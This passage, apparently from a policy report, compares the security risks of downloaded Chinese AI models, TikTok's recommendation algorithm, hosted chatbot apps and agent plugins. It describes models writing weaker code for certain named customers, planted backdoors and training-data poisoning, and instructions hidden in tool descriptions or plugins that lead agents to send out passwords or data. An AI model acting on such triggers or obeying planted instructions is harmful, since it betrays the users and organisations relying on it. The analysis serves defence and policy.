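CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which affected unrelated work. The Tibet result fits this explanation better than sabotage, because an industrial control system in Tibet would normally serve China, and Beijing has little reason to make it easy to hack.

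That reply does not cover American customers. Booz Allen (2026), a large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials in May on four Chinese coding models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's technical appendix describes giving each model the same task and changing only the stated customer. The customers included an American defence contractor, a Russian one and a Chinese entity, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Simis' *What's in America's Code* reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 percent more vulnerabilities, some of them obfuscated.

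The obfuscation is the most suspicious detail in any of these tests. A model with bad associations might write careless code, but the flaws in careless code are not usually disguised. Still, calling the code obfuscated depends on Booz Allen's judgement, and ordinary AI-written code can be confusing without anyone intending it.

In October, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reported a smaller gap in Qwen3-Coder. Luria's company, Hirundo, asked the model for the same app for an American and a Chinese defence contractor, and the American's was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. 三村 (2026), writing for a Japanese security news site, gives the underlying rates as 70 percent for the American contractor and 59 percent for the Chinese one, so most of the apps were hackable in both cases. Asking for secure code did not help the American contractor.

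Hirundo then removed the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. On ten other tasks, the modified model built working apps as often as the original. Hirundo was advertising its own product, so an outside team should repeat the test. If the result holds, it supports CrowdStrike's theory that insecure code is a side effect of political training. But it doesn't rule out sabotage, because the edit might also have removed a separate backdoor that depended on the same associations.

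Whatever its cause, this behaviour works like a backdoor triggered by context. The model writes worse code for customers named in certain ways, and Alibaba cannot switch the effect on or off in copies already downloaded.

### The public record on sabotage

Tests for hidden signals are much harder to find. CAISI's published work on agents mostly concerns hijacking by outsiders. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a marked improvement. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, although it resisted attacks developed by automated search less well than closed American models did. The earlier weakness therefore looks more like poor security work than deliberate sabotage,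 especially since hackers from any country could exploit it.

The GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI ran on downloaded weights, reports no test for planted backdoors. Neither does UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the model's hacking ability and its safeguards against misuse. Remler lists backdoors among the properties that evaluators can measure and wants government standards to cover them. But Syros and colleagues write that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Evaluators can test triggers they think of, such as the name of a government department, but not every possible phrase. Matsuoka adds that a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent, where the trigger could be a particular tool or something that builds up over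 several turns.

Proof of deliberate sabotage would require evidence such as an internal order, the training examples that taught the behaviour, or a trigger with no innocent explanation. No such proof against a Chinese developer is public. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no documented case of the full attack he describes, in which dormant behaviour spreads to many agents and a later trigger turns them destructive. The October results on Qwen3-Coder add to the evidence of bias but do not prove deliberate sabotage.

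An outsider has planted behaviour in a released Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text taught the model a way for users to get around its safety restrictions. They also cite Anthropic's finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. An American model trained on public data could also acquire a backdoor, so buying from a trusted company reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

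The American government may know more than it has published. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in the joint investigation's report that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and the report has a classified annex. The annex cannot count as public evidence of sabotage, but the lack of public proof is not very reassuring, because the methods for finding backdoors are poor.

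### The planted attack and Kaspersky's access

Suppose an intelligence service had wanted documents from one American shipbuilder. It might have worked through Kaspersky to find the shipbuilder's computers in Kaspersky's data, search them with a new threat indicator, and try another if the first found nothing. It could have changed its plans when the shipbuilder bought new software, and withdrawn the indicator after the search.

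A backdoor in a downloaded model has to work without any of this. Before release, its designers must guess that the shipbuilder will choose this model, connect it to the documents and let it read something from outside. They must also guess which agent software the shipbuilder will use, or make the backdoor work with several. If the shipbuilder fine-tunes the model, the backdoor may not survive. Even the hardened version in Zhan and colleagues' main tests failed between 24 and 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. The hardened backdoor in the smallest model failed 99 percent of the time when the marker appeared at the earliest point in the agent's work. Those models were far smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Sleeper Agents* gives some reason to expect larger models to retain a backdoor better. But if the attack fails, its designers probably won't find out why and cannot send a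 corrected version.

The backdoor must also stay hidden for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Since every user's copy contains the same evidence, one discovery anywhere could ruin the maker's business abroad. This should deter a company such as Alibaba more than a spy agency giving it orders. Detection is still poor, however, which weakens the deterrent, and a detection method invented in 2030 would do little for a company that lost its designs through the backdoor in 2027.

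Planted behaviour is useful to an attacker because it needs no suspicious connection to China and can spread into products whose buyers have never heard of the original model. The House committees point out that developers adapt and rename downloaded models without disclosing their origin. Planted behaviour is best suited to harm that does not depend on a particular victim, such as slightly weaker code for American government users in general. Kaspersky's access would have been far more useful for stealing one company's documents. That advantage shrinks if the company gives an agent its email, its files and unrestricted internet access, because the agent can then receive a planted signal and send the documents out.

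In 2024, the Commerce Department cut Kaspersky off from its American customers but let them keep the software they had installed. The same order against DeepSeek would leave any planted backdoor in every copy already downloaded, and DeepSeek could still trigger it by sending an email that the model reads. To address that danger, the government would have to get users to delete the weights or restrict what their agents can do, neither of which the Kaspersky ban required of private customers.

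## TikTok: control of a live recommendation algorithm

TikTok is a short-video app with more than 170 million users in the United States. ByteDance, a Chinese company, ran it there until January 2026, when a joint venture in which ByteDance holds a minority stake took over part of the work. The algorithm that chooses videos for users runs on the operator's servers, where the operator continuously retrains and adjusts it, unlike a planted backdoor, which doesn't change after release. Whether ByteDance still has ongoing access depends largely on what happened to the algorithm.

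### How the feed works

The app opens on the "For You" page, a feed of videos chosen for that user. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that each interaction, such as watching a video, following an account or leaving a comment, lets the system tailor the feed further. Recommendation systems of this kind generally go through the same cycle:

1. The app reports the user's behaviour to the operator's servers, including how long she watched each video before swiping away.
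2. The servers pick a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from all the videos available.
3. A trained model predicts how likely she is to finish, like or share each one.
4. The system combines the predictions into a score and sends the highest-scoring videos to her phone.
5. Her reactions become training data for the next version of the model.

A simple score for one video might be:

s = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ + b

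Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted probabilities that she will finish, like and share the video, and the a's are the values the operator puts on each of those actions. The term b is any boost or penalty the operator adds for other reasons. Suppose a news clip scores 0.60 and a cooking clip 0.55. If the operator gives the news clip a penalty of 0.10, the cooking clip comes first. Nothing on the phone has changed, and it still receives a list of videos.

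The operator can therefore change the feed by retraining the model, giving shares more weight than likes, or boosting and penalising particular videos. According to the Supreme Court, TikTok promotes and demotes some content to advance its business objectives and other goals.

This arrangement gives the operator all three powers without any special privileges on the phone. The operator can read users' behaviour because the feed depends on it, whereas Kaspersky's customers could turn off its cloud service and keep the antivirus program. It can change the feed from its own servers. It can also withhold the service, leaving the installed app with nothing to show, as TikTok did on January 18, 2025, the day before a US ban was due to begin. According to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), a filing in a lawsuit over the later sale, TikTok made itself unavailable in the United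 States and returned soon after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised more time.

Such a system is hard for outsiders to check because everyone gets a different feed, so there is no standard version to hash and compare. A user who sees few videos about Taiwan cannot tell whether the operator demoted them or the model predicted, perhaps correctly, that she would swipe past them.

### Data collection and covert manipulation

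According to Tech Policy Press, American officials were concerned that China could use the data TikTok collects for espionage or coercion, and could use the app's recommendations to manipulate Americans covertly. For both concerns, officials pointed to Chinese laws that require ByteDance to assist intelligence work and give the government access to private data it holds.

The evidence on data is fairly strong. The Supreme Court accepted that China had spent years accumulating datasets on Americans for its intelligence services. In December 2022 TikTok confirmed that ByteDance employees had accessed journalists' data. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* describes this as an attempt to track down reporters who had criticised the company. The incident shows that employees of the parent company could read individual Americans' data and were willing to misuse it for the company's purposes, but no one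 has shown that they did so for Beijing. TikTok argued before the Supreme Court that China had more efficient ways to gather intelligence. That may be true, but China could still use TikTok as an additional source.

The public court record contains no proven case of Beijing ordering a change to TikTok's American feed, so the concern about manipulation is more of a prediction. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, concluded that TikTok "would try to comply" if Beijing asked it to manipulate content in the United States. TikTok argued that a ban would burden speech protected by the First Amendment, including its own decisions about which videos to show.

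TikTok also offered a practical remedy called Project Texas. An American subsidiary would keep US users' data on servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company that would also inspect TikTok's source code. ByteDance would still own the app. ByteDance negotiated with the US government over these safeguards throughout 2021 and 2022, but officials decided that its proposed agreement did not adequately reduce the risks, and the talks stalled.

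Project Texas resembled the outside review that Kaspersky later proposed to the Commerce Department, but was probably harder to make work. A reviewer can inspect new code before it goes live, but an operator can change a feed without new code by adjusting a setting. Even a reviewer who saw every adjustment would have to judge its purpose. An operator might demote political videos to please Beijing, or because advertisers don't want their products next to an argument about abortion.

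### The 2024 divestiture law

In April 2024 President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It bars app stores and internet hosting providers from helping to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gives up control. The penalty can reach $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The law does not let the government pursue users.

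The Commerce Department's ban on Kaspersky two months later worked in a similar way. The effect on TikTok would have been much more drastic, because a video app is useless without servers, whereas an outdated antivirus program still recognises old viruses.

To escape the ban, TikTok needed a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app, which among other things requires Chinese owners to hold less than 20 percent. He must also determine that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates still under an adversary's control. This includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement on sharing data.

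Congress thus treated ownership and access as separate problems. A sale would not qualify if the American buyer owned all of TikTok but still depended on engineers in Beijing for updates. The two examples in the law correspond closely to the powers to change and to read. However, the law does not clearly forbid a buyer from using an algorithm that ByteDance wrote. A buyer that received a complete copy and never dealt with ByteDance again could reasonably argue that the two companies were not cooperating in the algorithm's operation.

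TikTok told the D.C. Circuit in May 2024 that such a clean transfer was impossible in the time allowed. It said new engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it, and would need ByteDance's software tools, which the law barred them from using. TikTok was asking the court to strike down the law, so it had an interest in making a separation sound hopeless. But its argument also implied that any buyer would still need ByteDance after the sale.

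### What the Supreme Court decided

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law and accepted both of the government's concerns as compelling. The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed on January 17, 2025, but relied only on the concern about data collection.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then used the test for laws that do not target the content of speech. Such laws must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Preventing China from collecting Americans' data fitted this test because it has nothing to do with what anyone says on TikTok. Preventing China from manipulating the feed was harder to justify under it, since concern about what a feed promotes is at least partly concern about content. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law to prevent the data collection alone.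 The Daily Signal reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, praised his colleagues for not endorsing the manipulation argument, which he thought came too close to permitting censorship.

The Court called its holding inherently narrow. It noted that many companies collect data, but that TikTok combined enormous scale and sensitive data with susceptibility to a foreign adversary's control.

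This reasoning supports the access argument, because it depends on data continuing to reach a company that Beijing can give orders to. It does little to justify restricting a self-hosted model, whose maker receives no data. The manipulation concern would apply more easily, since a downloaded model can carry political bias, but the Court did not rely on it. Even that concern would apply only in part, because DeepSeek cannot adjust a copy already on a hospital's server the way ByteDance could have adjusted its feed the week before an election.

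### The joint venture of January 2026

The law took effect two days after the ruling, but President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and issued five extensions, although the law allows only one, of up to 90 days. On January 22, 2026, a new company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture announced that it had taken over part of the American business. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement closely resembles the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

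| Part of the service | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the venture | ByteDance holds 19.9 percent. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15 percent each, and other investors hold the rest. |
| Rights to the algorithm | ByteDance reportedly keeps them and licenses the algorithm to the venture. |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm | The venture, using US users' data |
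| Storage of US users' data | Oracle's American cloud |
| Content moderation | The venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce, marketing and links with TikTok abroad | ByteDance's existing American subsidiaries |

ByteDance appoints one of the seven directors, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Strikes Deal to Offload US Operations*. The public evidence for the licence is a December 2025 memo in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told staff that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it for a fee. Trivium China (2026) found that the January announcement left it unclear who owns the algorithm.

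The fullest official account is a July opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). It concludes that federal employees may use the new TikTok because the venture operates independently and is retraining the algorithm. In August, Vought (2026) ended the ban on TikTok on government devices in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

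The opinion is weaker evidence than its official status suggests. Its facts about how the venture works come mainly from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. It also interprets an older law, under which the test is who developed, provided and owns the app, so it does not independently examine whether an operational relationship exists. Its reasoning is that ByteDance did not develop the current version because the venture is revising the most important component. It does not mention a licence. By the same reasoning, Moonshot did not develop the model that Cursor retrained for its coding product.

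In *Bytedance stories*, Masnick (2026) mocks the opinion's conclusion that a company with 19.9 percent of the venture does not own it. Ownership seems less important than he and the Justice Department make it, because a small shareholder whose engineers write the code has more access than a large one whose engineers do not.

In a letter, the general counsel assures the government that outside ByteDance staff may not "directly" access or retrieve anything from the secured American systems. The lawsuit's third petitioner, an anonymous former ByteDance employee, describes indirect access. According to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, most of the venture's data scientists are new, so ByteDance staff, some of them in China, help write the queries that search American users' data, and the results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging. Both accounts could be true, since ByteDance staff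 who help write a query and are then sent the results have not directly retrieved the data.

The former employee also says that the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app without ByteDance. No court has tested his claims. He lost his job and believes the deal reduced the value of his ByteDance stock. His allegation about the app's publisher is easier to check. In April 2026 the American app stores listed the publisher as TikTok Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary, and the app had the same Apple identification number as in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. If that subsidiary controls the listing, ByteDance has an update channel to American phones. However, the publisher's name does not show who writes or approves each update, and Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture* reports that Oracle reviews the software.

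The lawsuit asks the D.C. Circuit to declare that the deal broke the law. So far the government has argued that the petitioners sued too late and have no standing. Neither argument requires it to show that the deal ended ByteDance's operational role. In July the court left those arguments to the judges who will hear the whole case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. Germany and Austria now want European owners for TikTok's EU business because of the Chinese state's access to data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*. TikTok says the plan has no merit.

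### A copied algorithm under new control

Suppose ByteDance had handed over the source code and the trained model once, and the venture's own engineers had done everything since. ByteDance would then be in much the same position as DeepSeek after someone downloads its weights. Anything it had hidden in the software would still be there, but it could add nothing and would learn nothing about users. The venture would still change the feed every day, so an algorithm can keep changing after its original maker has lost access to it. A hospital could likewise retrain a DeepSeek model every week without giving DeepSeek any access, as long as the hospital made the new versions itself.

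If ByteDance still writes the code that the venture retrains, then ByteDance still maintains the American algorithm, with an inspection added. This is closer to the situation of the British phone companies, which had to wait for an evaluation before installing most Huawei patches. The inspection may be good, but somebody has to repeat it for every release.

Retraining also does not necessarily remove all of ByteDance's influence. In the score above, training on American data changes the predictions (the p's), but does not by itself change the values the operator puts on each action or any rule that penalises certain videos. If ByteDance had left such a rule in the code, it would go on demoting the same videos even though the retrained model predicted users' tastes more accurately. The model might reinforce the effect by learning from past data that few people watched those videos. The venture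 could find an explicit rule by reading the code, but bias in the trained model would be harder to find. Whether retraining removed that bias could depend on whether the venture started from scratch or from ByteDance's weights, which its public statements do not specify.

The licence also gives ByteDance legal leverage. Beijing seems to have had some say over the transfer, since President Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving the deal. Beijing might later press ByteDance to end the licence. ByteDance could then sue, but a lawsuit would not switch off servers that the venture controls.

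On the public evidence, the American TikTok is more like a maintained product than a downloaded model. A hospital running a downloaded DeepSeek model could keep using it as before if DeepSeek cut off all contact. ByteDance's subsidiaries, however, run the American TikTok's advertising and its links with the rest of the world, and TikTok has said that new engineers would need years to take over the code. If ByteDance cut off all contact, the venture could probably keep ranking videos for a while, but it would have to replace its advertising operation and perhaps its supply of foreign videos, and it might struggle to repair the app when something broke.

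## Hosted AI models and apps

DeepSeek's chatbot app is more like TikTok than like the model files DeepSeek publishes, because it sends what the user types to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs. DeepSeek can read the conversation, change how the answers are produced and cut off the user's access, even if its servers run the same weights that a hospital has downloaded.

### One question to the app

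Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot app whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, and attaches the patient's discharge letter. A hosted service typically handles the request like this:

1. The app sends the question and the letter to the provider's servers, along with account details, the phone's internet address and its identifiers.
2. A filter may check the text and reject it before it reaches the model.
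3. The provider's software assembles the model's input. It can add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and results from a web search.
4. The software passes this input to whichever version of the model the provider is running that day.
5. Another filter may check the answer and interrupt or replace it.
6. The servers send the answer to the phone and keep whatever records the provider wants.

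The nurse controls only part of the input x in the formula y = R(f(x; θ)). The provider controls the rest of x, the weights θ and the surrounding software R, and she cannot inspect any of them.

DeepSeek claims all three powers in its own documents. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects and stores personal data in China, keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and may share it with public authorities. DeepSeek asks users not to submit health information, but its servers would still receive the nurse's letter. DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company modify, suspend or end its services, and close the accounts of people it considers a risk. Users can limit what DeepSeek does with a conversation by switching off "Improve the model for everyone", but the conversation still goes to China.

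A chatbot app on a phone has nothing like Kaspersky's kernel-level access. Phone operating systems isolate apps from one another, so it cannot normally search the user's other files or shut down another program. But people give chatbots their contracts, diagnoses and unfinished code, which an intelligence service might well prefer to the web addresses, hashes and suspicious files that Kaspersky's cloud service mostly collected. Deleting the app stops the collection but does not by itself erase what is already on the servers.

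### The Czech warning and the open database

In July 2025 the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, rated the threat from DeepSeek's products as high. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) covers the app, the website and the API, but exempts models that run locally and cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. The government banned DeepSeek's products from official devices the same week, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*.

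The agency found that the app "almost certainly" collects everything users provide and stores it in China. It also reported transfers to servers belonging to Huawei and the state-owned operator China Mobile, and evidence that DeepSeek had shared data with ByteDance. A partner agency told it that the app also sends data to servers in Russia managed by a Chinese company.

Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found disguised code on DeepSeek's login page that could send some login information to China Mobile. Christakis recounts in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek blocked data transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance company, after South Korea's privacy regulator intervened.

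Many of NÚKIB's technical findings concern poor security. The iPhone app switched off a built-in protection and sent some device data unencrypted. That data can include the phone's name, which is often the owner's name. The app also used an outdated encryption method, with keys written into its code. The Android app did not properly check that it was connected to DeepSeek's server, so an attacker on public Wi-Fi could impersonate the server and steal passwords. These flaws look more like the result of haste than of espionage, because they are of little use to DeepSeek, which receives the data anyway, but could help almost anyone else.

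NÚKIB published its conclusions without the underlying tests, and some of those conclusions come from unnamed partners. It judges that China is highly likely to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence, based on Chinese law and earlier Chinese hacking, but it cites no case of China doing so.

The clearest public evidence of what DeepSeek records came from a database that the cloud security company Wiz found on the open internet, with no password, in January 2025. It contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6, including users' chats in plain text and the secret keys that programs use to access DeepSeek's services. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz found it within minutes, so others may have found it first. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it.

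A hospital that runs its own copy of a DeepSeek model could make the same mistake with its own logs. It would then expose its patients' data, but not the conversations of other DeepSeek users.

### Filters on the server and censorship in the weights

DeepSeek's official app may start to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and then remove the answer. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the company's servers monitor questions and answers and can overwrite a reply. In early 2025, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* judged that most of the censorship happened in such filters and that the downloadable model showed less of it.

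The downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 still censored some prompts. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. The censorship persisted when R1 ran privately, so DeepSeek must have trained it into the weights. In 97.3 percent of cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. The collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, so its size does not indicate how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship. Christakis notes that CAISI also tested DeepSeek's models on downloaded weights, so the party narratives it found cannot have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

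Tests of a hosted model can't easily distinguish censorship learned in training from censorship applied by a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. A fluent answer that follows the party line could result from either training or a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's reasoning often contained sensitive terms that its final answer left out. Either could explain the difference, and some of it may arise because the reasoning is longer than the answer.

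Once DeepSeek had released R1's weights, it could no longer change the trained censorship in users' copies, though users can try to remove it. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to do so, although Hirundo reported success with Qwen3-Coder. But DeepSeek can revise a filter at any time. If the police in Beijing arrested a politician in the morning, DeepSeek could block his name by the afternoon, perhaps only for users in one country, and those users could not switch the filter off.

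### Announced and unannounced changes

DeepSeek announces many of its changes. Developers choose a model by putting its name in each request. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company pointed the name "deepseek-chat" to eight models in turn between December 2024 and April 2026, then scheduled the name for retirement in July. On August 13, 2026, it put a new version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro behind the existing name, so customers using that name got the new model without changing anything. The switch did not affect a hospital that had downloaded the earlier version.

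Researchers noticed such shifts before chatbots were common. A 2022 study found significant changes in a third of the machine-learning services it tested. A 2023 study compared versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Continuous monitoring was too expensive until recently. One project that tested five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to detect changes. It uses the probabilities that some services report for the most likely next tokens. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. These vary a little even when nobody has changed anything, so the team compared each set of 24 readings with the next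 24 and flagged a change only when the difference was far outside its usual range.

The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This is partly because they monitored more open-weight models, but the rates differ too. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes between them, about one for every four years of monitoring a model. The other providers, which mostly host open-weight models, had about one for every year of monitoring a model. The team found no change in DeepSeek's own API, but they observed it for only about a month, which is too short to conclude much.

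When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and another host, Fireworks, did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new chips or software, so many of the changes may have been harmless.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can then make it begin with the same token every time. The team checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from the American host Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely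 different one with twice as many weights. A customer who missed the notice would have got the new model under the old name.

A model's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, can change in the same way. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. None of them required changing the model's weights or anything on users' phones.

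### Chinese weights on American servers

When an American cloud company runs DeepSeek's weights in its own data centres, DeepSeek has no more access to customers' questions than it would if a hospital hosted the model itself. The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not apply, but any censorship or backdoor in the weights remains.

When another company hosts a DeepSeek model, that company, not DeepSeek, can log questions, add instructions and replace the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected three changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Fireworks between June and December 2025, and one in DeepSeek-R1-0528 at Crusoe, another American host. Whatever caused these changes, DeepSeek could not have made them without the host's cooperation.

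The host can also withdraw the model. Baseten, an American hosting company, shut down its shared R1-0528 service on December 19, 2025, as announced in *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)*. It shut down its shared DeepSeek-V3.1 service the following June, after which every request to it returned an error. *Model Deprecation (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax m2.5)* recommended GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, as a replacement. Customers who wanted the old weights could ask Baseten for a dedicated deployment, download the weights themselves, or find another host, so Baseten had less power to withhold a model than a company whose model nobody else can run.

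This arrangement removes most of the problem that the DeepSeek app creates for an American official worried about Beijing. A hospital in Germany might be less reassured, since its host must follow US government orders. An order like the one that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 could cut the hospital off from a Chinese model, at least until it moved the weights elsewhere.

### How customers can find out who runs the model

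Customers may not be able to tell from a product's name which arrangement they have. Suppose a clinic buys a note-taking program from a local software firm. The program sends each note to the firm's server, which forwards it to DeepSeek's API, and the answer comes back under the firm's logo. NÚKIB warned that users may not realise a product depends on DeepSeek. DeepSeek says its privacy policy does not cover the users of such products, and leaves it to the developer to tell them what happens to their data.

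The clinic could disconnect its network to see whether the program still works. If it stops, something it needs is probably running elsewhere, but the test does not reveal where. Monitoring the clinic's traffic would show only the software firm's address, because the firm contacts DeepSeek from its own server. The clinic therefore has to ask the firm, and preferably put the answers in the contract:

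- Which companies receive the text, including any that the firm uses only when its main host is busy?
- Which version of the model is running, and can the host replace it under the same name?
- Who writes the hidden instructions and filters?
- How long does each company keep the text, and who can read it?
- How much notice will customers get before the model changes or disappears?

A company that sells access to a model may not be running the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The team tested 24 models from three popular services, and 11 failed a check of whether they were the model advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own API and about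 37 percent through the resellers. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results. These were grey-market sellers, so the failure rate is weak evidence about established cloud companies, but customers of any host have the same difficulty checking which model is running.

Open weights make a host easier to check, because the customer can get a genuine copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2025) describes a way to test a hosted model against a copy that the customer runs locally. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a simpler test, in which models are repeatedly asked to pick a number, letter or colour. Each model picks some answers more often than others, so a different pattern of choices suggests a different model. A check took 250 requests and cost less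 than five cents for the models priced in the paper.

A hidden instruction can also cause a mismatch even if the model is the right one. A dishonest seller who recognises the test can send only the test requests to the genuine model. Neither test shows who is keeping a copy of the clinic's notes.

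## Agent software, plugins and automatic updates

A company that runs its own model does not have to send its prompts to an outside server, but it still needs other software to use the model. Much of that software is updated every few weeks, sometimes automatically. These programs can give their suppliers access that the model weights do not.

### The layers around the weights

The inference program, such as vLLM, loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Companies and volunteers maintain vLLM, and an installed copy changes when an administrator upgrades it.

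Some models also have an architecture too new for the standard software, so their makers write extra code and publish it next to the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to load models, runs such code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". If the user turns it on without naming a fixed version, the library checks the maker's page whenever it loads the model and fetches anything new. A restart on day 30 could then run a program that the maker wrote on day 29, even though the weights have not changed since day 0. Code that runs while a model loads is a known danger. Matsuoka cites the security firm JFrog, which counted about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face and described one that gave an outsider control of the computer as it loaded.

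The agent program gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it proposes and returns the results to it. Plugins extend the agent and include skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular task. Tool servers are separate programs that offer the agent functions such as searching a database, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server may run on the user's machine or the supplier's.

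| Layer | Who usually maintains it | How it changes | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's maker | The user replaces them | Nothing by themselves |
| Inference program | An open-source project | An administrator upgrades it | All questions and answers, and the server account it runs under |
| Load-time code | The model's maker | At any restart, unless the user fixes a version | The same as the inference program |
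| Agent program | A software company, sometimes the model's maker | Often by itself | The user's files, commands, passwords and network |
| Local plugin | Anyone with an account on a registry | The agent or the user fetches a new version | Usually the same as the agent |
| Remote tool server | Whoever runs the server | At any moment, with no download | Whatever the agent sends it |

A remote tool server also influences the agent through the text it returns. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. The agent may then send out private data while appearing to use the tool normally.

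Chu divides an agent system into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Checking the hashes of the weights, for example, cannot detect a malicious plugin. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no defence against attacks that come through the wider ecosystem, such as plugin registries, and build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger.

### Day 30 at an engineering firm

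Suppose an engineering firm runs a fixed DeepSeek model on its own server, with a fixed version of vLLM and no load-time code. Its developers use a coding agent that updates itself at startup, and a plugin from a public registry that files bug reports and also updates automatically. By day 30, nobody at the firm has deliberately changed anything. Each supplier could have made different changes:

- DeepSeek could have changed nothing on the firm's machines. It may have published a better model, but the firm does not have it.
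- The agent's maker could have changed the instructions the model receives, the commands the agent runs without asking, and the address to which it sends questions. A new version could copy the firm's source code to the maker, or send questions to a different model while displaying the old name.
- The plugin's author could have changed its code and its instructions, perhaps adding a line that tells the model to include a password file in every bug report.
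- The registry's operator could have delivered a different file under the plugin's name, or removed the plugin.
- The authors of the packages inside the agent and the plugin could have changed their own code, which runs with the same permissions. The firm has probably never heard of them.

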